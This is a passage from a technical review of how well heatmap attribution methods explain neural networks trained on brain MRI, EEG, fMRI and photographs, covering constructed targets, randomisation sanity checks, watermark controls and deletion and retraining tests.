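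Training a network on the target region alone would be a better test for suppressors. If that network predicted the residual as well as one trained on the whole brain, the other regions would be unnecessary. Siegel and colleagues do not report this test.

A network probably needs the other regions more for some targets than for others. The team aligned every scan to a standard template, which scales heads to a similar size. The hippocampus in an aligned scan therefore already shows its volume relative to the head, so the network has less to subtract. For the gyrus rectus, the team removed 425 components from a set of at most 444 measurements, which takes out almost everything the rest of the cortex could predict, not just a few global influences.

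They discuss the problem in a supplement on the causal structure of their targets. They write that the region alone determines a raw measurement, so a network could in principle ignore the rest of the brain, though in practice it may use proxies such as the ventricles. The correction removes the proxies, but the network must now judge the region relative to the global effects that the correction subtracted. They acknowledge that this could plausibly explain heat outside the region. They consider this relative judgment realistic, because a doctor also has to judge a small hippocampus against the shrinkage normal for the patient's age.

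They still count such heat as an error because they regard suppressors as a technical detail and think medical heatmaps should prioritize regions directly related to the target. This criterion matches Wilming and colleagues' association requirement, which doesn't test faithfulness, so the main text is wrong to say that any heat outside the target can only be a failure of the attribution method.

The networks may have used suppressors even though SmoothGrad's maps are clean. Gradients would reveal suppressors, but the team kept only the top 1% of each map, which could have removed them. For example, if a network gives half its total weight to a target of 5,000 voxels and spreads the other half evenly over a million voxels elsewhere, the full map has an RMA of 0.50. Each target voxel has 200 times the value of each outside voxel, so keeping the top 1% removes nearly all the outside weight and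 raises the RMA to 0.99, even though the network relies heavily on the rest of the brain.

This weakens the case against LRP more than the case against GradCAM. A map that misses the target is still wrong even if there are suppressors elsewhere, because the masking check shows that the network relies on the target. But some of LRP's distant hotspots could be real. With all four sets of rules, its false positive rates were highest for the insula, the postcentral gyrus and the hippocampus, in that order. Of the targets in the table of error rates, these three also have the most correlated voxels outside the intended region. Eight targets are too few to be sure of the pattern, and correlated voxels outside the region can't explain all the hotspots. For the pallidum, all the correlated voxels were inside the region, yet up to 45% of LRP's maps had a distant hotspot, compared with 1% of SmoothGrad's.

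### Artificial diseases

In the second stage, Siegel and colleagues combined pairs of corrected measurements into two "artificial diseases", because real diseases often affect several places at once. A person had the first disease if the area of their gyrus rectus was above the 60th percentile and the volume of their caudate was at or below the 40th. The second disease combined a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus. The team left out people between the 40th and 60th percentiles on either measurement to make the classes easier to separate.

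The networks classified 83% and 80% of people correctly. About 75% of the people were controls, so a network that always answered "control" would have done only slightly worse.

SmoothGrad again had high RMAs, but RMA can't show whether a method found both regions. The ground truth was the two regions combined, so a map with all its heat in the caudate would score 1. Such a map might be correct for some people. Someone with a large caudate can't have the first disease, whatever their gyrus rectus looks like, so the network could classify them from the caudate alone. A fairer test would use only the patients, for whom both regions matter, and score each region separately.

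### White matter lesions

In the third stage, a network predicted the total volume of a person's white matter hyperintensities, which are lesions that appear bright on a type of MRI called FLAIR, from a FLAIR scan. The ground truth was an automatic outline of each person's lesions. SmoothGrad located the lesions best, although its maps for individuals were less sharp than its maps for single regions.

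Siegel and colleagues give inconsistent figures for this network's accuracy. They report an R² of 0.93 in two places, but in their results section they write that R² ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 over all the targets. That range exactly matches the ten corrected measurements, so they probably left out lesion load by mistake.

The R² of 0.93 matters because the team didn't correct lesion load for the rest of the brain. Older people have more lesions and larger ventricles, so a network could roughly estimate lesion load from the ventricles. Ventricle size is unlikely to predict lesion load this well, which suggests that the network measured the lesions themselves. Some heat on the ventricles could still be faithful. The target was the volume of lesions near the ventricles, so if the outlines included lesions elsewhere in the white matter, the ground truth was larger than the region that determined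 the answer.

This stage uses unaltered scans of real disease, but the lesions are as conspicuous as the artificial ones. A map of image brightness might also score well, and the benchmark doesn't include one for comparison.

### Brain age

The last stage has no exact ground truth. The team trained a network to predict age from the scans of 27,513 healthy people and made heatmaps for another 1,172. They compared the 17 hottest regions in each map with 17 regions that, according to published research, change consistently with age. SmoothGrad's maps overlapped well with the published list.

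With 101 regions to choose from, a random ranking would match about 17% of the list. But the list is coarse. It includes the whole cerebral cortex and the whole cerebral white matter as single entries, along with the ventricles, the cerebellum, the brain stem and most of the deep structures, which together cover nearly the entire brain. The 101 regions also include the separate folds of the cortex, and a map that highlighted many of those would score lower, even though the cortex as a whole is on the list. Siegel and colleagues describe this stage only as a plausibility check, and it supports the choice of SmoothGrad much less than the single-region tests do.

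### The reversed ranking on photographs

GradCAM and LRP became popular partly because they do well on photographs. To see whether their poor results were specific to brain scans, Siegel and colleagues tested the same methods on 7,769 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used the two-dimensional version of their network and counted heat as correct if it fell on the labelled object. The ranking from the brain scans reversed, with LRP and GradCAM now having high RMAs and SmoothGrad scoring lower.

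Their explanation is that developers designed and tuned these methods for photographs. GradCAM uses a late layer, where a network that recognises dogs has combined edges and textures into something like a dog. A lesion or a slightly thin patch of cortex isn't built from parts this way, and may be smaller than one cell of GradCAM's coarse grid. LRP's developers chose rules that gave clean outlines of objects. In a brain scan, these rules may favour the sharp borders of the ventricles over the gradual changes in brightness that mark many deep structures.

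Input times gradient, the simplest form of LRP, worked well on the brain scans, which supports this account. The problem therefore seems to be the later rules, not the idea of passing relevance back through the network.

Siegel and colleagues suggest that one cause may be the way these rules treat negative contributions. Suppose a unit in a middle layer computes t + h₁ − h₂, where t = 2 comes from the target region and h₁ = h₂ = 5 both come from the ventricles. The ventricle terms cancel, so the output of 2 depends only on the target. The plain rule gives the target a score of 2 and the ventricles 5 − 5 = 0. A rule that counts only positive contributions divides the output between t and h₁ in the ratio 2 to 5, so the target gets 0.57 and the ventricles get 1.43, although they had no effect on the output. In a photograph, ignoring the evidence against a label may help keep the heatmap on the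 object. It makes less sense when the network predicts a volume, because evidence for a smaller volume matters as much as evidence for a larger one.

However, the comparison changed more than the type of image. The photograph network classified images into categories, while most of the brain networks predicted a number. The team also treated negative scores differently, kept the top 5% of each photograph's map but the top 1% of each brain map, and used a different baseline for DeepLift. Any of these differences could have affected the ranking.

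The ground truth for photographs is also much weaker. A network may recognise a boat partly from the water around it, and a faithful map would then score lower for showing the water, so Siegel and colleagues call the object outlines a proxy. SmoothGrad may have scored lower because it was less accurate on photographs, or because it correctly showed that the network used the background. LRP and GradCAM may have scored well because they highlight conspicuous objects whatever the network uses, as Clark and colleagues found for LRP with watermarks. The reversal is strong evidence that success on photographs doesn't carry over to brain scans, but it doesn't show that LRP and GradCAM explain photographs correctly.

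SmoothGrad's advantage on brain scans held when Siegel and colleagues repeated the analysis with DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. They didn't test transformers, functional MRI or scans from outside UK Biobank. Researchers at the University of Tübingen plan to build more targets of this kind and use them to compare attribution methods across different types of network. Their project, *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, runs from 2026 to 2028.

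## Controls that scramble the model, the labels or the image's role

Some controls work on any classifier, including one trained on a clinical dataset, which lacks the known answer that planted signals and constructed targets require. In these controls, the researcher breaks something the heatmap should depend on, such as the trained weights, and checks that the heatmap changes.

### Scrambling the weights or the labels

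Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that an edge filter, which does not use a classifier, can produce pictures much like some popular heatmaps. They proposed two randomisation tests that an edge filter would fail.

The first test scrambles the model:

1. Compute the heatmap of an input for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
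3. Work down through the network until every layer has random weights.
4. At each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

In the second test, the researcher shuffles the labels among the training examples and trains a new network of the same design until it has memorised them. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, these networks got more than 95% of the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. The researcher then compares the new network's maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels. If the map for a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on shuffled diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

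Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from before and after they scrambled the network's weights, using several measures of similarity. These included rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. They tested a standard photograph network and smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and clothing. Gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were scrambled. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

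Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients were harder to judge. The outline of a bird was still visible after the team scrambled many layers, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

### Why the signs matter

An invented image shows how both results can be true. Half its pixels have a value of 5 and half have a value of 1. The gradient at each pixel is randomly 1 or −1, and scrambling the weights produces a new random set of gradients. Input times gradient gives each pixel a score of 5, −5, 1 or −1. The correlation between the maps before and after scrambling is about zero. But if the signs are removed, both maps are copies of the image, and their correlation is 1.

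This point had already caused a dispute. The team's earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In a published reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for Integrated Gradients to two choices. The team had dropped the signs of the scores and included pixels that must score zero whatever the weights are. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel scores zero, and nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black. Two sets of random positive scores have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half their positions.

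When Sundararajan and Taly excluded the black pixels, the correlation fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. They got the same correlation when they multiplied the image by random numbers, so the remaining similarity came from the image. Restoring the signs reduced the correlation to zero.

Adebayo and colleagues responded in the full paper by reporting correlations with and without signs. They still warned that a viewer could mistake a random network's map for a real explanation. Both sides have a point, because the attribution values do depend on the weights, but many published heatmaps show only their magnitude, not their sign.

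### What a pass or a failure proves

Passing these controls shows only that a heatmap is sensitive to the weights or labels. In the earlier two-channel example, the gradient map is (1, −1). Randomizing the weights would change this map, so it passes, even though half of its heat is on a channel with no brain signal. A method that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would also pass, because any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, but its maps would be useless.

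Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved a version of this for SSIM. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, so maps of pure noise get close to the best possible result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage over smoother methods. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than plain gradients in the paper's randomisation tests but better when the team blurred the highlighted areas and measured the effect on the output.

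Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful map may change only a little after scrambling. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the output can't depend on the grass, however the weights above them are set, and the map should leave it blank before and after scrambling. Strong activity in the lower layers also tends to keep influencing the output. Suppose a unit receives equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, and the strong ones are ten times as active. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if random weights give the strong inputs a positive total, the weak inputs' total exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so scrambling one layer may leave the output largely unchanged.

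They therefore recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest scrambling from the bottom up, which would destroy the strongly active features first.

A method can also fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a map from a random network may highlight the digit, and so may a correct map from a trained one. They designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained two photographs, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and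 highlighted the relevant photograph. They judged the maps by eye, which is weak evidence of accuracy but enough to show that the method isn't always insensitive to the model. Aligned brain scans may cause the same problem as digits, because the ventricles are conspicuous and in nearly the same place in every scan.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the weight test. One version averages the maps from 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another, so noise may not be the main reason methods get different results.

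Their other version compares the entropy ξ of the scores before and after scrambling the whole network:

change = (ξ_after − ξ_before) / ξ_before

Entropy is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. A random network should give a less orderly map, so a larger rise in entropy after scrambling counts in the method's favour. This version of the test avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel, but it also ignores where the scores are. If scrambling only moved the high scores to the other side of the image, entropy would not change. No method did best on every task.

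Despite these criticisms, a reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) requires the result of at least one of these tests, and adds that a largely insensitive method should not by itself support strong claims about a model's reasoning. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) calls the label test extremely time-consuming, because networks take a long time to memorise random labels.

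### Opposite results in EEG and fMRI

Two brain-imaging studies from 2023 ran both tests and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal used their simulated EEG, and Thomas and colleagues used real fMRI maps from three experiments. The table compares their results with those of Adebayo and colleagues.

| Method | Photographs and digits | Simulated EEG | fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
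| Gradient | Changed | Changed little | Among the best |
| Guided backpropagation | Changed little | Changed little | Among the best |
| Guided GradCAM | Changed little | Mixed | Among the best |
| GradCAM | Changed | Changed | Not tested alone |
| Input times gradient | Depended on signs | Changed | Weaker |
| DeepLift and LRP | Not tested | Changed | Weaker |

Thomas and colleagues compared every method with DeepLift and set no cutoff for failure, so a "weaker" result doesn't mean the method failed. By contrast, the EEG study flagged any method whose similarity after scrambling exceeded 0.3, and flagged it more strongly above 0.5.

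The similarity measure could explain much of the reversal. The EEG study used SSIM and the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, while Thomas and colleagues used mutual information. In the invented image above, scrambling reduces the correlation between the input-times-gradient maps to zero, but their mutual information is still 1 bit out of a possible 2, because the size of each score reveals the pixel's value. If two gradient maps had a correlation of 0.5 after scrambling and their scores were normally distributed, their mutual information would be only 0.21 bits. Input times gradient would therefore do better on correlation and the gradient would do better on mutual information, as in the two studies.

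This doesn't work as well for guided backpropagation. If its maps had barely changed in the fMRI study, mutual information would have been high too, since a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to about 1.2 bits.

The number of filters per layer may explain that difference. Adebayo and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis in which guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input even when the weights are random. This reconstruction should be more stable when it averages over many filters. The EEG network had 32 filters in each convolutional layer, while the fMRI networks had 4 or 8. Averages over 32 random contributions vary about a third as much as averages over 4, so changing the weights should affect the EEG maps less.

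The data also differed. Each recording in the EEG timing task had a single planted response, like a digit on a black background, so random and trained networks could reasonably have similar explanation maps. A whole-brain fMRI map has no such single object. Noise may also have helped the plain gradient in the fMRI study, since SmoothGrad, which averages the noise away, did worse.

The label tests might not be equivalent either. Thomas and colleagues trained their networks on shuffled labels for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, compared with at most 100 for the normal networks. The networks learned 76% to 95% of the shuffled labels, depending on the experiment, while their accuracy on held-out data stayed close to chance. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal don't report how well their networks memorised the shuffled labels, and a network that had failed to learn them would be closer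 to an untrained one.

The difference in similarity measures seems the best explanation for why the EEG and fMRI results disagree on the gradient and input times gradient, and the number of filters is a plausible explanation for guided backpropagation. Applying both measures to both sets of maps would be a simple test of the first explanation. Until then, the EEG study's conclusion that gradients are not specific to the model or class shouldn't be extended to other brain classifiers, and neither should the favourable fMRI result.

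The gradient located the planted responses fairly well, but its EEG maps were similar when the network's weights were random. Some of its accuracy may therefore have come from the recording rather than from anything the network had learned. Scoring the random network's maps against the planted window would show how much, and would give a more demanding baseline than a uniform map.

### Changing what a watermark means

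Clark and colleagues used a different control in their 2026 watermark study of cats and dogs. They trained three groups of networks. The watermark was a clue to the class in the first group's training images, uninformative in the second's and absent from the third's. They then tested every network on the same images. Each group contained 25 networks, trained from five random starts on each of five splits of the data.

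They computed heatmaps for 1,440 test pictures, with and without the watermark. Their measure is the average size of the scores in the watermarked area divided by the average over the whole picture:

relative importance = mean |rᵢ| in the watermarked area / mean |rᵢ| in the picture

If heatmaps reflect useful information, this ratio should be highest for the first group. If they reflect suppressors, it should be high for the second group too. If they reflect novelty, it should be high only for the third. The doubling of heat described earlier appeared in all three groups.

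The table shows how much of the variation in relative importance each factor explained. The edge filter and the raw image are baselines that ignore the network, so its training can't affect them.

| Method | Watermark visible or not | All three kinds of training | Clue or not a clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 31% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 11% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 10% | 2% |
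| LRP, epsilon rule | 67% | 8% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 54% | 15% | 3% |
| Edge filter | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Raw image | 51% | 0% | 0% |

Gradient SHAP approximates SHAP by averaging gradients at points between the input and a baseline. The epsilon rule is close to the plain form of LRP, and the alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately.

Training had a larger effect when the comparison included networks trained without watermarks. Their heatmaps gave the watermark the most heat, which may be partly correct, since it did affect their outputs. The watermark also received extra heat in networks trained with uninformative watermarks. This is harder to justify, because their AUROC was about 0.89 whether half the test pictures had a watermark or none did. Some of this heat could arise because the networks used the watermark as a suppressor, to recover the part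 of the animal underneath it.

The 2–3% figure understates the effect of learning, because Clark and colleagues calculated it from pictures with and without watermarks together. For the two groups in that comparison, the watermark's visibility explained 61–70% of the variation, leaving 30–39% for everything else. The watermark's role in training explained roughly 5–10% of that remainder, which is still a small share.

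Clark and colleagues used absolute values as a general measure of importance, but dropping the signs may also have hidden a difference between the networks. A network that uses the watermark as a clue should consistently treat it as evidence for a dog, while a network for which the watermark is uninformative has no reason to favour either class. Both could give the watermark large scores, but positive and negative scores would cancel out more in the second network. Sundararajan and Taly's results suggest repeating the comparison with signed scores.

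### Reversing the colour code

To find out why the attribution methods highlighted the watermark, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant light. The pictures contained the same information, the networks classified them about as well as before, and the edge filter gave the same result. But with Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule, adding the watermark now lowered the relative importance of the watermarked area. Integrated Gradients showed the same drop for the two groups of networks trained with watermarks and no clear change for the third. With deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule, adding the watermark still raised the area's importance.

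This can happen with input times gradient, which multiplies each pixel's value by its slope. If a bright pixel has a value of 0.9 and a slope of 1, its score is 0.9. After the reversal, the pixel's value is 0.1 and its slope in an equivalent network is −1, so its score is −0.1. The pixel has the same effect on the output, but the magnitude of its score is a ninth of what it was.

With Integrated Gradients, the reversal also turns a zero baseline from a black image into a white one. If the baseline were an average image, reversing the code would flip the signs of both the slope and the pixel's difference from the baseline, so their product, the score, would stay the same. For this method at least, the result is therefore a reason to be careful with zero baselines and doesn't show that every heatmap depends on brightness.

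A second experiment altered the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. In one training set, half the animals were darker and half the vehicles were brighter. Networks trained on it relied on brightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on pictures where brightness was no longer a clue. Four of the five methods gave the brightness channel more importance in brighter pictures, whether or not brightness had been a clue in training. The fifth, deconvolution, responded to altered brightness only when it had been a clue.

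### How far this applies to brain data

Clark and colleagues used photographs, one type of convolutional network and the default settings of five methods. Siegel and colleagues showed that rankings from photographs can reverse on brain scans, so the percentages in the table shouldn't be applied to brain data.

The results are most relevant to brain scans with bright lesions, which Clark and colleagues also mention. The reversed colour code has a close equivalent in MRI, where the fluid in the ventricles is dark in a T1-weighted scan and bright in a T2-weighted one. With a zero baseline, a method that multiplies by the voxel's value could give the ventricles little heat in the first scan and a lot in the second, even if the networks relied on them equally.

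But Siegel and colleagues' constructed targets are strong evidence that SmoothGrad doesn't merely follow the image. In the same kind of unaltered scan, SmoothGrad nearly always highlighted the structure the network had learned to measure, whether that was the pallidum, putamen, hippocampus or caudate. A map based only on the image would highlight the same structures every time, so it could not succeed on all four.

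Researchers can use the same idea without knowing the correct heatmap. They can train networks to predict diagnosis, age and sex from the same scans, then check whether the heatmaps differ. They can also report how closely each heatmap resembles the raw scan and an edge-filtered version of it. A heatmap that closely resembles either one provides little evidence about the network, though it could still be right, since a lesion can be both bright and informative.

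### The dead salmon

In a well-known null control for neuroimaging, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, 2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotions the people were feeling. They then tested each voxel for a difference between the photographs and rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, without correction for multiple testing, 16 of 8,064 voxels appeared active, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. About eight would be expected by chance if the tests were independent. No voxels appeared active after standard corrections.

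The dead salmon was a useful test because the correct result was known to be no brain activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) applies this lesson to neural networks. It points out that heatmaps and several other kinds of explanation can look plausible even for networks with random weights, and argues that researchers should test explanations against explicit alternatives.

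The closest equivalent in the earlier comparison of patients with multiple sclerosis and healthy controls would be to shuffle the diagnoses among the participants. The group differences around the ventricles should then disappear for all six attribution methods, because both shuffled groups would have ventricles of similar size. This would check the statistics but wouldn't show which methods were right.

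A more informative test would keep the real diagnoses and scramble the brain-age network's weights. If a method still gave higher heatmap values to the patients' ventricles than to the controls', the difference would come from the anatomy in the scans, because a random network has learned nothing about age.

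## Removing inputs, retraining and repeating

Scrambling a network tests whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned, but not whether the highlighted inputs affect its output. Deleting those inputs and checking how the output changes tests this more directly. Like scrambling, deletion needs no reference map, so researchers can use it with any classifier. Thomas and colleagues used it to test their fMRI maps.

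### Blanking the highlighted inputs

In an occlusion test, also called a deletion test, the researcher ranks the inputs by their scores, replaces the highest with a neutral value such as zero, and records the model's output. They then replace the top two, the top three and so on. A common summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall in the output over K steps:

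AOPC = (1/K) Σₖ [f(x) − f(x₍ₖ₎)]

Here x₍ₖ₎ is the input without its k highest-scoring entries. Suppose a classifier's probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 as a researcher removes three electrodes in the heatmap's order. The AOPC is 0.6. If removing electrodes in a random order gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the AOPC is 0.2, so the heatmap's order did better than the random one.

*Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models* compared seven attribution methods on EEG classifiers for imagined movements, reactions to errors and drowsy driving. Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and LRP clearly beat random maps. Removing less than a tenth of the data, in order of the scores from these four methods, lowered the average probability of the predicted class to below 0.2. The gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation mostly did no better than random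 maps.

This ranking is probably due in large part to replacing inputs with zero. In a linear model, setting xᵢ to zero lowers the output by exactly wᵢxᵢ, which is the input-times-gradient score. The paper offers this as a partial explanation of the result, but it also means the test favours methods defined in nearly the same way as the test itself. The gradient describes the effect of a small change, and setting an input to zero is usually a large one.

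Even the better methods failed on some recordings. In one case, the network gave the wrong class a probability of 0.6, and the heatmap's top electrode was CP3. Deleting CP3 raised that probability to 0.98. The map may have been wrong, or the network may have responded oddly to a flat electrode, which was not in its training data. In a separate test, the researchers blanked only short stretches of one electrode, at most 2.3% of the data, to keep the recordings close to normal.

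Structural scans have the same problem, since blanking the hippocampus leaves a hole that no training scan contains. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in photographs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on pictures altered the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was still there, so the original network must have failed largely because the altered pictures were so unlike its training data.

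### Two copies of one signal

Redundant inputs cause a different problem. Suppose a study has equal numbers of patients and controls, and voxels 1 and 2 are exact copies, with a value of 1 in patients and −1 in controls. Model A computes x₁ and model B computes x₁ + x₂. Both classify by the sign of the result and guess if it is zero. The table gives their accuracy after the researcher sets voxels to zero.

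| Test | Voxel 1 removed | Voxel 2 removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, not retrained | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Model B, not retrained | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Either model, retrained | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Model B uses both voxels equally, but removing either one doesn't change its accuracy, so someone who tested one voxel at a time would conclude that neither matters. Measuring the output f instead of the accuracy helps, because removing one voxel lowers f from 2 to 1 for a patient. But if the model converts f to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−5f)), the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993.

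When voxels are removed cumulatively, accuracy reveals the pair's importance only after both are gone. In a real scan, a region may contain thousands of nearly identical voxels, so accuracy could stay high until most of the region is removed.

### Occlusion tests on large EEG models

In EEG-Xplain (September 2026), Ma and Wang apply occlusion tests to five pretrained EEG models and six attribution methods. They compare AOPC with that of a random order. They also mask channels and time segments one at a time, average the resulting fall in the output over many recordings, and calculate the Spearman correlation between these falls and the average heatmap scores. The correlation is 1 if both rank the features in the same order. They replace a masked channel with its average value and a masked time segment with random noise of the same mean and variance. They don't retrain the models, and they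 use only recordings that the model classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.7.

The table shows the correlations for channels in TUAB, a collection of clinical recordings that the models classify as normal or abnormal. Each cell gives the correlation for normal recordings, then for abnormal ones.

| Model | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.71, 0.98 | 0.59, 0.99 | 0.12, 0.47 |
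| EEGMamba | 0.59, 0.71 | 0.99, 0.90 | 0.24, 0.19 |
| LaBraM | −0.15, 0.55 | 0.72, 0.63 | 0.38, 0.26 |
| EEGPT | 0.06, 0.49 | 0.72, 0.67 | Not computable |
| BIOT | −0.35, 0.09 | −0.41, 0.76 | 0.65, 0.45 |

No method was best for every model. GradCAM did worst overall, which Ma and Wang attribute to its design for convolutional networks. Most of these models are transformers that cut the recording into patches, so their internal units have no direct counterpart on the scalp. Ma and Wang also suggest that LaBraM and BIOT may not have learned the task as well, which would leave less of a pattern for any method to find. The evidence is thin, however, because the TUAB results appear to come from only two people, one with normal recordings and one with abnormal recordings.

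The occlusion column casts some doubt on the test itself. Occlusion scores a feature by how much the output falls when the feature is masked, which is almost the same quantity that Ma and Wang compare the scores with. Its correlation should therefore be close to 1, but for BIOT on normal recordings it was −0.41. The two calculations must differ somehow, possibly because Ma and Wang get a channel's score by adding up the scores of its patches. If the patches contain copies of the same evidence, masking the whole channel lowers the output by much more than the sum of the drops from masking each patch alone.

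Results were weaker for time segments. Ma and Wang tested these on recordings of generalized periodic epileptiform discharges, which are abnormal bursts that repeat at fairly regular intervals. They suggest that the evidence is spread over several segments, so the model can rely on the surrounding segments when one is missing. Periodic discharges seem especially likely to cause this, because each burst is nearly a copy of the last. Averaging over recordings may also have hidden real effects, because a burst can occur in the first second of one recording and the third second of another, whereas an electrode stays in the same place.

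There were also few segments to rank. Three of the models divided each recording into only five, which can be ranked in 120 ways. Eight of those rankings, or 7%, give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so the 0.8 that four methods achieved on CBraMod isn't strong evidence. For SHAP on EEGMamba, the correlation was 1, and Ma and Wang report p < 0.001. But the probability that a random ranking would match perfectly is 1 in 120, or about 0.008. They also made 18 comparisons with five segments, which makes it more likely that at least one would match perfectly by chance.

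Ma and Wang conclude that explanations of current EEG models are more faithful over channels than over time. That may be true, but the channel and time tests used different recordings, replacements and numbers of features.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to separate the loss of information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. They compute a heatmap for every training and test image, replace the top-scoring pixels (from 10% to 90% of the image) with the average colour, and train a network from scratch on the altered images. They train five networks for each setting. A better heatmap should produce a larger drop in accuracy.

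On three collections of photographs, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random at choosing which pixels to delete, and were often worse. Squaring their scores made them slightly better than random. Squaring can't change the order of positive scores, so the improvement must come from strongly negative scores, which moved from the bottom of the ranking towards the top.

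SmoothGrad also did poorly, despite its success on Siegel and colleagues' brain scans, possibly because Hooker and colleagues averaged the signed gradients, so positive and negative values could cancel. The version of SmoothGrad described earlier takes absolute values before averaging. It is closer to a variant that averages squared gradients, which was among the best methods Hooker and colleagues tested.

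Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried the signal. They used a deliberately bad ranking that put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features, but when they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until they reached the informative ones. They take this as proof that retraining is necessary.

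ROAR gives the right answer if the aim is to find informative features. But all 16 features shared a strong disturbance, so the original model would have used the uninformative ones as suppressors to cancel it. Deleting them without retraining damaged the model, which correctly showed that it depended on them.

The two-voxel table shows the same difference. After retraining, models A and B have identical results, because the new network can use whichever voxel remains. An accurate heatmap of model A, which highlights only voxel 1, fails ROAR because accuracy stays at 100%. A map that highlights both voxels passes, even though model A never uses voxel 2.

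Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the heatmap. They argue that if accuracy falls, the original network very probably used the deleted inputs. Redundancy weakens that argument, as model A shows. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR assesses which variables matter to a model's accuracy rather than to a particular prediction. A doctor who wants to know why a network diagnosed one patient therefore learns little from ROAR.

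Retraining is better suited to questions about the data. For example, Siegel and colleagues used it to check that their constructed targets depended on the intended region. But it doesn't distinguish signal from suppressors, because a refitted model also does worse without a suppressor, as in the earlier heartbeat example.

### Why blurred maps do better

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the shape of the deleted area can matter more than its position. They deleted half of each bird picture without using a heatmap, then retrained the network. It classified 71% of the pictures correctly when the deleted pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed a single rectangle at a random position. A network can estimate a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't fill in the middle of a large deleted area this way.

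They then blurred ordinary heatmaps. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it can't make a map more informative about what the network does. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although some of the differences were small. It also improved 78 of 81 results in ROAD, a variant of ROAR intended to be fairer. Before any blurring, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in retrained accuracy between methods.

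A two-feature example from the same paper shows why a better ROAR result needn't mean a better explanation. The label depends only on feature 1, and a heatmap highlights whichever feature the model is supposed to rely on. Replacing this heatmap with one that highlights feature 1 for every model improves the ROAR result, but the new heatmap contains no information about the model.

The experiments used photographs, but brain scans probably have the same bias because neighbouring voxels share much of their signal. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a map's smoothness along with its ROAR result. For brain scans, researchers could also compare each heatmap with equally smooth random maps instead of with scattered random voxels.

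The pattern of deleted entries can also reveal the class. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applied ROAR to recordings from people with and without autism as they looked at emotional faces. It used the average heatmap for each group and emotion to choose which entries to delete. If each emotion has its own pattern of deletions, a retrained network could recognise the emotion by which entries are blank. Accuracy would then stay high even if the heatmap had found all the signal.

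### Keeping only the highlighted data

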